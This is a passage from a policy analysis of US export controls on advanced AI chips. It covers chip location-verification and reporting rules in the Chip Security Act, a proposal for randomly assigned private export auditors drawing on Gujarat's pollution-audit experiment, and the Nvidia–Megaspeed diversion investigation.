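Commerce would then have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms if it considered them appropriate. If the act became law in December 2026 on these terms, chips might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027 or a stronger one until the end of 2030. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first two steps. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the delay and to the word "periodic", since a company that knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training,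 but both criticisms are reasonable. Commerce could address both without a change in the law by acting before the deadlines and using surprise audits.

The reporting duty may be the bill's most valuable part. A company would have to tell BIS whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, and whenever there was evidence of tampering. It would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. A prolonged lack of confirmation would be enough to require a report, so a seller would not have to decide first whether a customer was a smuggler.

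The usefulness of the reports will depend on the length of that grace period. If companies had to report every chip as soon as it missed a ping, BIS would get more reports of broken hardware than it could handle. If they had a month to investigate, smugglers could get the servers to China before BIS learned they were missing. Commerce could set different periods for different losses, such as a day if hundreds of chips go missing from one site and a few weeks if a single server does.

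Lawmakers have attached the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A senior House Republican released the bill's full text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements will probably become law, although their details may differ from the March version.

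### Who should hold the data

The March text would allow but not require Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. A government register would let officials identify the owner of a chip that isn't reporting its location, and they would still have the register if a distributor went bankrupt or they had a dispute with Nvidia. But hackers could steal it, as they could the database that Grunewald and Fist propose.

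If Nvidia keeps the records instead, BIS has to trust the company to notice missing chips and report them promptly, even when they belong to a large customer. BIS could reduce the risk of missed or late reports by requesting fresh pings from randomly chosen chips and comparing the results with Nvidia's reports. It would then need to hold only a sample of the data.

Holding the data also changes the company's legal position, because it adds to what the company knows. A seller that can see a customer's last thousand chips have stopped reporting will find it hard to claim it had no reason to question the next order. This is a good reason for governments to want companies to have the data, and perhaps one reason companies were slow to collect it.

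### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

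Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that they agreed the technology was largely available. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on H100 chips. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its customers to use such a tool, which is strong evidence that the basic method is feasible.

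It is fairer to call the technology untested, because Fleet Intelligence has not had to work across millions of chips whose owners may want it to fail. Trade associations argue that the technology should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety replies that this is a catch-22, because nobody can validate it on that scale without deploying it. A gradual introduction would address both concerns. The Commerce Department could start with large orders from new customers in the countries where it sees the greatest risk, measure how often chips in permitted locations fail to reply, and then extend the requirement.

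### Privacy, security and sales

Fleet Intelligence collects more than pings, which reveal little about what a chip is doing. It also collects data on a server's health and activity, which can suggest how busy a cloud company is. Nvidia has run its own cloud service, and a customer might reasonably not want to share this information with a supplier that is also a competitor. Nvidia could address this objection by separating the location check from the rest of the tool, so that an operator could prove where its chips were without sharing data on how it used them.

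Some sites, such as military or intelligence data centres, stay off the internet for security reasons and cannot answer pings. Supporters of the bill point out that audits could cover these sites, as the Center for AI Safety explains. This is a good reason to keep several verification options in the law. Commerce would have to limit the audit option to buyers that really need to stay offline, or any buyer could avoid pings by disconnecting its servers and asking for an audit.

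The more serious security objection is that any new channel for communicating with a chip might let hackers in or let the US government switch the chip off. Beijing has warned Nvidia against adding vulnerabilities to its products, according to Parameter, a financial news site. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* replies that an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act required Commerce to ensure that the mechanisms did not create exploitable weaknesses. The draft also prohibited features that could disable chips without due process. A location check also doesn't need the ability to control the chip.

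Foreign buyers may still doubt that the government will stop at tracking location. In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would also have kept unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to propose that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which a system would verify before they could connect. That proposal weakens the assurance that the technology will be used only for tracking. Publishing the location software for outside experts to inspect would help reassure buyers, as would a clear legal ban on using it to disable chips.

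The last objection is that tracking will cost American companies sales. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should not harm the AI chip industry. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules were already adding work for honest customers there. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval to buy chips. BIS could encourage adoption by giving faster decisions to buyers whose chips reply reliably.

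Some buyers will refuse any tracking, and as Chinese chips improve, they may find it easier to buy those instead. A legal requirement would at least keep careful American companies from losing sales to less careful American competitors. If only Nvidia insists on location checks, a buyer who dislikes them can go to another American chipmaker. Under the Chip Security Act, that chipmaker would have to secure its exports too.

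## Independent auditors

Location checks miss unplugged chips and do not show who controls the rest, so somebody usually has to visit the building. BIS can make few such visits, and a seller may not want to discover that a good customer is smuggling chips. In their March 2026 working paper, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose giving the job to private firms. Importers of certain goods, including AI chips, would have to hire an export auditor, a private inspector accredited by BIS who checks that exported goods are still with the approved user.

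### From the audit plan to the report

Accounting firms, manufacturers, start-ups, and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could all apply for accreditation. BIS would also have to approve each auditor's audit plan. For chips, a plan would presumably set out how many sites the auditor will visit, how it will choose them, and what it will check there. Random visits would be the standard method, but auditors could propose cheaper alternatives.

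At a data centre, the auditor would count the servers, compare the total with the expected number, and pick a few for closer inspection. In the more detailed version that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first supplies an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the auditor. On arrival, the auditor confirms who those people are, which is a sensible precaution because one of the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The auditor then checks the serial numbers of a random sample, tests whether the machines work, looks for tampered labels, and takes photographs that record the time and place.

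Asking for documents a week ahead would warn a smuggler that a visit was coming. BIS could avoid this by making all importers keep an up-to-date inventory, as data centres with validated end-user status already must. Auditors would need an inventory anyway, because BIS's existing records show what a buyer has received but not what a site holds now. Even without an inventory, an auditor might notice that a building is far too small for the servers a customer has bought.

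Aarne and Grunewald would have auditors report to BIS when they find evidence of a violation. Avellar and Grunewald would require a report after every visit, listing the chips the auditor checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations. This seems better, because if auditors report only problems, BIS cannot tell a site that passed its audit from one that nobody visited.

BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan, for example by skipping half its visits. It would be much harder to catch an auditor that made every visit but ignored empty racks.

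Counting servers also does not show who is renting them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a separate audit of a cloud company's billing records and usage logs to work out how much computing each customer received. Their paper predates the November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule makes such audits more useful because a data centre's need for a licence can now depend on how much computing a customer received.

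### Two legal routes

BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence. For example, it could approve an export of servers to Malaysia only if the buyer hired an auditor. BIS has used similar conditions before. Its January 2026 rule for China requires tests by an independent laboratory. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that one kind of trusted status under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule depended on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country.

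A licence exception would let a seller ship without a licence if the buyer used an approved auditor. This would give companies a strong reason to accept audits. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that auditing a $100 million order would cost about $5,000 a year, while a three-month wait for a licence costs the seller about $2 million.

However, under an exception, BIS could not examine the buyer before the chips leave. The shell company behind the $120 million order in 2024 could have signed a contract with an auditor, received its 300 servers and sent them to China before the first visit. BIS would therefore be wise to keep the licence requirement for new buyers and offer the exception only to those that have passed several audits. Neither route covers sales that need no licence, so BIS would have to extend its licence requirements to reach buyers in much of the world.

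### How many visits are enough?

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. To see what this implies, let *q* be the chance that an auditor visits the site where a particular chip should be in any given month. The chance of no visit in six months is (1 − *q*)⁶, so the target requires

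1 − (1 − *q*)⁶ = 0.95.

This gives a *q* of about 39%. The chance that an auditor has visited is then 63% after two months and 78% after three.

Seventy visits can cover so many chips because each data centre holds thousands. If the million chips were spread evenly over 178 sites, about 5,600 at each, visiting 70 different sites in a month would cover 39% of the chips. Real sites vary greatly in size, so the estimate assumes that auditors visit the larger ones more often.

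Audits would cost about $2.5 million a year for each million chips, or roughly $3,000 a visit and $2.50 a chip. Aarne and Grunewald put the annual cost at 0.005% of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip. They call their estimate an upper bound because auditors would look for savings. But $3,000 seems low for a visit that includes travel, testing servers and writing a report. Even if visits cost ten times as much, audits would add only 0.05% of the purchase value a year, so the case for them does not depend on the exact figure.

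The 95% figure is less secure because it assumes that each month's draw is independent, so that a recent visit does not lower an importer's chance of another. It also assumes that a visit always reveals missing chips. If auditors overlooked half of the diversions at the sites they visited, the monthly chance of detection would fall to about 20%, and the chance within six months to 73%.

A bigger problem is that smugglers can spread out their chips so that audits find fewer of them. If auditors chose sites strictly in proportion to their size, the 2,400 chips in the $120 million order would have had a 17% chance of a visit in the first month and 67% over six months at a single site. But a smuggler could divide them among 24 shell companies with 100 each, and auditors would then probably visit only about one of the 24 sites in six months.

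Evidence from pollution inspections also suggests that auditors should not choose every site at random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, that doubled government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimate that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, because the regulator concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest.

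Chip auditors could visit every large new buyer within weeks of delivery, and visit buyers again after failed location checks. They would still need to make some visits at random, or a smuggler who looked respectable would escape inspection.

With a 39% chance of a visit each month, the average wait is about two and a half months, so many visits would come too late to recover the chips. These visits could still help BIS stop the next order.

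### Who chooses the auditor?

The proposal's main weakness is that importers would hire the auditors. An auditor that reports missing chips loses a client and may frighten away others, while a reputation for leniency may attract clients. Importers also have little reason to pay for a careful audit when a cheap one satisfies the law. If prosecutors are right, the "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case is an example of this problem.

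Research on other kinds of audit suggests that this is a general problem. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) found that when regulation forces companies to buy audits, the extra demand comes from smaller companies with little interest in them, and that smaller audit firms and less experienced auditors do the work. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that when a global clothing brand inspected its suppliers' working conditions, its own auditors recorded more violations than outside ones.

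Large accounting and inspection firms have reputations to protect, which should encourage them to audit honestly. Manufacturers are a worse choice because a server maker would be inspecting its own customers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on how to fix this also comes from Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly audit. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The rules limited how many years an audit firm could work for the same factory, and dishonest auditors could lose their certificates. But factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, while taking and analysing all the required samples cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably making up their results.

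Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat, or "back-check", 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

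Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke. Back-checks at those plants found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

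The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. J-PAL, the research network that publicised the experiment, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that air and water pollutants together fell by 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest audits, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst violations.

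Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment cannot show how much each change mattered. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the timing could be a coincidence. The effects might also fade over time if auditors and back-checkers began to collude. Still, Gujarat found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditors, and factories pay a fixed price.

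### What this implies for chips

Chip audits could follow the same model:

| | Original proposal | Gujarat model applied to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The importer | BIS, by random draw from accredited firms |
| Who pays | The importer, at a price it negotiates | The importer, through a fixed fee to a central fund |
| Who checks the auditor | BIS, by overseeing the audit plan | BIS or an independent inspector, by repeating some visits without warning |
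| What the auditor gains from accuracy | A better reputation | Higher pay and more work |

This would remove the price competition that Aarne and Grunewald hope will make audits cheaper. That is a small loss, since the audits would cost little compared with the chips. Firms could still compete for a larger share of the work by doing well in back-checks.

BIS could also choose a different firm for each visit. A smuggler with a $120 million order can easily afford to bribe an inspector who earns $3,000 a visit, but would find it riskier to approach a new firm every time.

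If BIS repeated 20% of the visits, it would need to do about 170 back-checks a year for every million chips. It would have to do them soon after the audits, or an auditor could argue that the chips had disappeared in between. In Gujarat, the typical back-check came ten days after the audit.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, where many plants broke the rules. If only 1% of data centres had missing chips, an auditor who never left the office and reported every site as clean would agree with 99% of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution from the economist David Rahman, which is to change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. BIS could arrange for an honest data centre to move a few servers without updating its inventory, and see whether the auditor noticed. It could also require auditors to bring back signed replies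 from randomly chosen chips, which the auditors could not fake.

Honest reports will change little unless BIS acts on them. Gujarat's factories once went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the results. BIS has a similar weakness. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that BIS had not processed the results of its own visits in China. Even prompt penalties might not deter a shell company, because unlike a factory it can close and leave nothing behind. BIS would have to pursue the people behind the company and warn sellers about them.

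### Getting into foreign data centres

A BIS officer who wants to visit a data centre abroad may need help from the host country's government as well as the owner. A private auditor can get access by contract. The importer would agree to surprise visits before receiving the chips, and would lose future supplies if it broke the agreement. Large inspection firms may also have local staff who speak the language and can reach a site within a day.

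The importer often rents space in someone else's building, so it would also need the landlord's permission for the auditor to enter. BIS could require that permission before the chips ship. An auditor who is refused entry should tell BIS the same day, because a smuggler would otherwise gain time by inventing reasons for delay.

Contracts will not be enough to make audits possible everywhere. China's Data Security Law might stop an auditor in Shenzhen from sending BIS a chip count. Other governments may object to private firms gathering information for an American agency. BIS could refuse to allow chip exports to places where auditors cannot work, although this would be as much a diplomatic decision as a technical one.

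### Auditors or more government inspectors?

Private auditors would still need supervision. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could start the programme in two to five months, and that running it would take six to 14 employees. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), BIS had 247 export enforcement positions in fiscal 2024, so running the programme would take up 2% to 6% of them.

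They think BIS can probably manage this with its current resources, since it already vets companies and reviews reports for the validated end-user programme. That may be optimistic. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* (2026) reports that the inspector general found BIS had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls work. BIS would also need more staff than the estimate includes to do the back-checks, unless it hired another private firm to do them.

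BIS could instead make all the visits itself. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $151.9 million for 290 more agents and about 40 more export control officers abroad, on top of the existing 25, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. That comes to about $460,000 per person. If an officer can make 100 visits a year, roughly in line with BIS's past totals, the 840 visits a year for each million chips would take eight or nine officers and cost about $4 million. This is more than the $2.5 million estimate for private auditors, but both figures are rough, and the difference is trivial compared with the value of the chips.

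Government inspectors also have no client to please. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. This is plausible for agents who build cases against large American companies, but an officer who finds an empty warehouse in Johor may do as much good without bringing in any money.

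The better argument for private auditors is that their number can grow with the trade. If chip exports double, importers' fees will pay for twice as many visits, whereas BIS would have to ask Congress for more officers, then recruit them and post them abroad. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs, and that its last bureau-wide planning exercise was in 2016.

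Private auditors and BIS officers would work best together, with the auditors doing the routine counting and the officers repeating a fifth of the visits and going first to the most suspicious sites. At 100 visits each, two officers could make the repeat visits for a million chips. If Congress will not pay for even those two officers, BIS should not offer a licence exception that relies on auditors whose work nobody checks.

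## Megaspeed: a test of relying on the seller's own checks

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, show what can happen when no outsider repeats a seller's checks. Nvidia vetted the company, visited its sites and told officials how many chips Megaspeed had received. Reporters and congressional investigators have since found gaps in all of this work. Nobody has proved that any of the chips went to China.

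### The review in 2023

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese company, 7Road. An October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, drawing on a press investigation, describes 7Road as a cloud business owned by the Chinese government. When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, it listed "7Road International" as an alias of the group's companies in Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Ganguly's *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (2026) uses corporate records to trace a network of companies linking Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, but past investment does not establish who owns Megaspeed now.

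Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees under oath on 2 December 2026 that its customer review "did not find any red flags". Neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

Megaspeed's lack of revenue was not damning, since a new cloud company has little to rent out until it gets chips, but it left unclear who was paying. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership and possible ties to sanctioned entities.

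Ownership also determined whether BIS would review Megaspeed's orders. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to supply a company in Singapore only if it had a Chinese parent, and they had to work out for themselves whether it did.

In fairness to Nvidia, BIS did not publish its list of 11 red flags for chip sales until May 2025. But a 2023 review could not have covered what Megaspeed later became, and Nvidia could have investigated the company again as its orders grew into the billions of dollars.

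### Purchases and Chinese customers

According to Senator Cotton's letter, Megaspeed's purchases in 2024 made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales. Shilov reports in *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* that the purchases allegedly totalled roughly $2 billion and that Megaspeed had planned to buy another $3.2 billion worth of chips. Cotton also writes that the chips took a complicated route through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and that Megaspeed's offices in Singapore and Malaysia were almost empty.

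Several sources connect Megaspeed to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer. The reviewers tried to test Megaspeed's cloud services but could not get access to any. BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the same day as Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments for computing rentals, but this account is second-hand and weaker evidence than the rest.

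All of this could fit a legal business, since the old rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad from non-Chinese owners. A cloud company that served one large Chinese customer might well take payment in advance and offer nothing to the public, but a smuggler's accounts could look much the same. To tell the two apart, someone had to go to the data centre and count the chips, because rented chips stay there.

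### The crates in Malaysia

The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation.

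American officials also found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to Cotton's letter. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a building still waiting for power or cooling. But boxed chips are easy to move, and officials cannot tell from one visit whether the owner means to install them or send them elsewhere.

Nvidia's staff had a similar experience during a site check in Malaysia, when they were told they could not open the crates, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis of the 183-page transcript of Teter's interview. Teter responded by putting Megaspeed on Nvidia's internal "no-sell" list. Mollman reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the Senate a similar reason, saying that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

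Up to this point, Nvidia did what an enforcement partner should do after a sale. It sent people to inspect, and when they were refused, it gave up a large customer that was not on any government blacklist. But Teter testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision. Malaysian officials may not have heard either. In December 2026 the chairman of Mida, Malaysia's investment agency, said it had been unaware of Nvidia's claim about the blocked inspection (Rao (2026), in *Tengku Zafrul says Mida unaware of Nvidia's blocked inspection claim*).

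### When did Nvidia stop selling?

The accounts of the date conflict:

| Who | When Nvidia stopped | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Justice departments | June 2025 | Joint statement, November 2026 |
| Nvidia spokesman | June 2025 | Statement to *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in November 2026 |
| Teter | October 2025 | Testimony under oath, December 2026 |

Teter, who ordered the block, said he was "certain" of October but unsure about anything earlier. He was speaking from memory more than a year later, while the two departments may have relied on documents. Nvidia may have paused shipments in June and made the ban formal in October, but that would not fully reconcile the accounts, because the departments date the "no sell" listing itself to June. Both dates remain possible until Nvidia or the government publishes the internal record.

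The difference matters because BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June. If Teter is right, Nvidia left Megaspeed off its no-sell list for about four months after that visit, although Nvidia had known since May that investigators were interested in the company.

The ban did not stop deliveries, whether it began in June or October. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg finding from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. They were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. If the ban began in October, the servers might already have been on their way. That is much harder to believe if it began in June, because the GB300 was a new model that reached customers in quantity only in the second half of the year.

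Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A server maker unaware of the block could have filled Megaspeed's orders in good faith. Supermicro says it had independently banned dealings with Megaspeed, but other companies make servers with the same chips. Nobody has publicly identified the seller of the November shipment.

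### A count that was 50,000 short

Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had received through its hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. At the price of the November shipment, 50,000 chips would be worth more than $2 billion, though older models cost less.

The 50,000 chips in the shortfall could all be running in Malaysia. But an inventory check can detect a missing chip only if that chip is on the seller's list. Suppose a customer has received 150,000 chips and the seller's list contains 100,000. Inspectors who find all 100,000 will report that nothing is missing, even if the customer has sold the other 50,000.

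Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data centres, but two of the operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed might have moved its machines after the visits, or rented the space under another company's name. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy.

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Megaspeed had by then refused to let Nvidia's staff open the crates, whichever version of the dates is right. In December Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. It later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. These later checks may have answered the question about the crates, but they imply that Nvidia gave its November assurance too soon.

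A simple calculation shows why the quality of a check matters so much. Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that a customer has diverted chips, and *d* the probability that the check would reveal it. If the check finds nothing, the probability of diversion becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 30%. If a check that would reveal nine out of ten diversions finds no problem, the probability falls to about 4%. If the check would reveal only two out of ten, the probability falls to about 26%, so officials would have learned almost nothing. Closed crates and an incomplete list both reduce *d*. A government that hears only that a seller found no problem cannot tell which kind of check the seller made.

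Nvidia also had to decide how many missing chips would be cause for concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that, in 2025, Teter might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's latest generation at the time, as a sign of smuggling. This is defensible for a very large customer. At the 0.45% annual failure rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, an owner of about 11,000 chips would replace about 50 a year. For a customer with 100 chips, though, 50 would be half the order. A percentage would be a better threshold than a fixed number, but someone should still ask to see the broken chips.

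### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia denies knowingly selling to smugglers. Huang said in his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. He also said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and promised to keep investigating and to cooperate with government inquiries. He replied "It was not a lie" when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about diversion.

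Teter's testimony supports part of this. He said that no one had raised a concern about diversion and that he did not know "even today" of Megaspeed sending Nvidia chips to China. He also objected to the idea that Nvidia should be able to find its chips after selling them, comparing the chips to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that ended up with ISIS.

The comparison works for a single chip that has passed through several resellers, but badly for Megaspeed, because no buyer of a laptop or a truck accounts for nearly 2% of the maker's sales in that line of business, as Megaspeed did. Nvidia also knew enough about Megaspeed's sites to send inspectors there, and has since introduced software for monitoring where its chips are.

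Nvidia's stronger argument is that it checked with the US government. The company said in November 2025 that it had asked whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that officials said no. If so, Nvidia could reasonably conclude that continued sales would be legal, and its ban went further than officials had asked. Its spokesman also said that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components.

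Officials can tell a company that it need not drop a customer without having concluded that the customer is honest. They may have lacked the evidence to restrict Megaspeed, or wanted to avoid alerting a suspect. Nobody has published the exchange, so it is unclear who gave the answer and what that person knew. If the official had not heard about the crates, he or she had less information than Nvidia did. The timing is also awkward, because Nvidia says it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when it told reporters that it did not have to stop.

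Huang's stated belief does not settle whether Nvidia met its legal duties. The EAR defines knowledge broadly, so a seller that ignores strong warning signs may have "known" about a diversion even if its chief executive sincerely believed there was none. Warning signs are not themselves violations, however, and if all of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia and the company had no Chinese parent, Nvidia may have broken no export rule by supplying it.

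### Who was in charge of the checks?

Huang told the House committees that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He first denied that anyone had told him about the block, then said he had learned of it "at some point". Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away". At the Senate hearing, Huang agreed that Teter had told him about the block, but said he had learned the reason for it only that week.

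Chief executives of large companies do not follow every customer, and Teter never said outright that he had told Huang the reason. The evidence about who else was responsible for compliance is more worrying. Huang initially said Teter was ultimately responsible for export compliance. Teter said that he oversaw the team but did not head it, and called compliance a "companywide effort". When a congressman concluded that no single person had been in charge, Teter replied, "I think that's right." The two committees' Republican chairmen questioned whether Nvidia had maintained even basic compliance systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026).

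Huang also had a conflict of interest. By his own account, he had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. During that time the government investigated Megaspeed and Nvidia decided to stop supplying it. Teter testified that Huang "accepted" the block, and described no attempt to reverse it. Even so, no employee should have to ask a chief executive in that position to give up a customer. A company could avoid this by requiring executives to declare such interests and having independent directors make decisions about the customer.

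Nvidia has announced some changes that could help. It has created the positions of Chief Compliance Officer and Vice President of Global Intelligence, and its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Its Chief Security Officer will report directly to Huang. A compliance chief would at least make clear who is responsible. The position will be much more useful if its holder can stop a sale without Huang's approval and report directly to the new board committee. Huang did not specify either power in his statement.

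### What nobody has proved

No public evidence shows where all of Megaspeed's chips are. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that diversion had occurred. By default, it will now refuse licences to supply them.

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that American and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed were still open the next day. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has given Alice Huang a stern warning over possibly inaccurate declarations, but found insufficient evidence of an offence. No prosecutor has publicly charged her. US prosecutors have charged Shuwei Shao, whom they accuse of hiding server orders for Megaspeed, but no court has tested the allegations.

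Malaysia has not settled the matter either. Its trade ministry, Miti, said in November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. The ministry is working with customs officers to find out whether the companies re-exported any imported chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). It had visited data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, but called the visits routine monitoring (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). It has also asked Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed*, 2026).

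The customs inquiry could be the most informative of these investigations, because it can compare what came into Malaysia with what left. It will still miss any servers that smugglers exported under a false description. The best evidence would be a complete list of serial numbers from the server makers and a physical count of the machines, including the ones in crates.

### How to close the gaps

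At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Megaspeed case suggests that officials need independent evidence of who owns the buyer, how many chips it received, where the chips are and whether anyone has refused an inspection, but need not watch everything a seller does.

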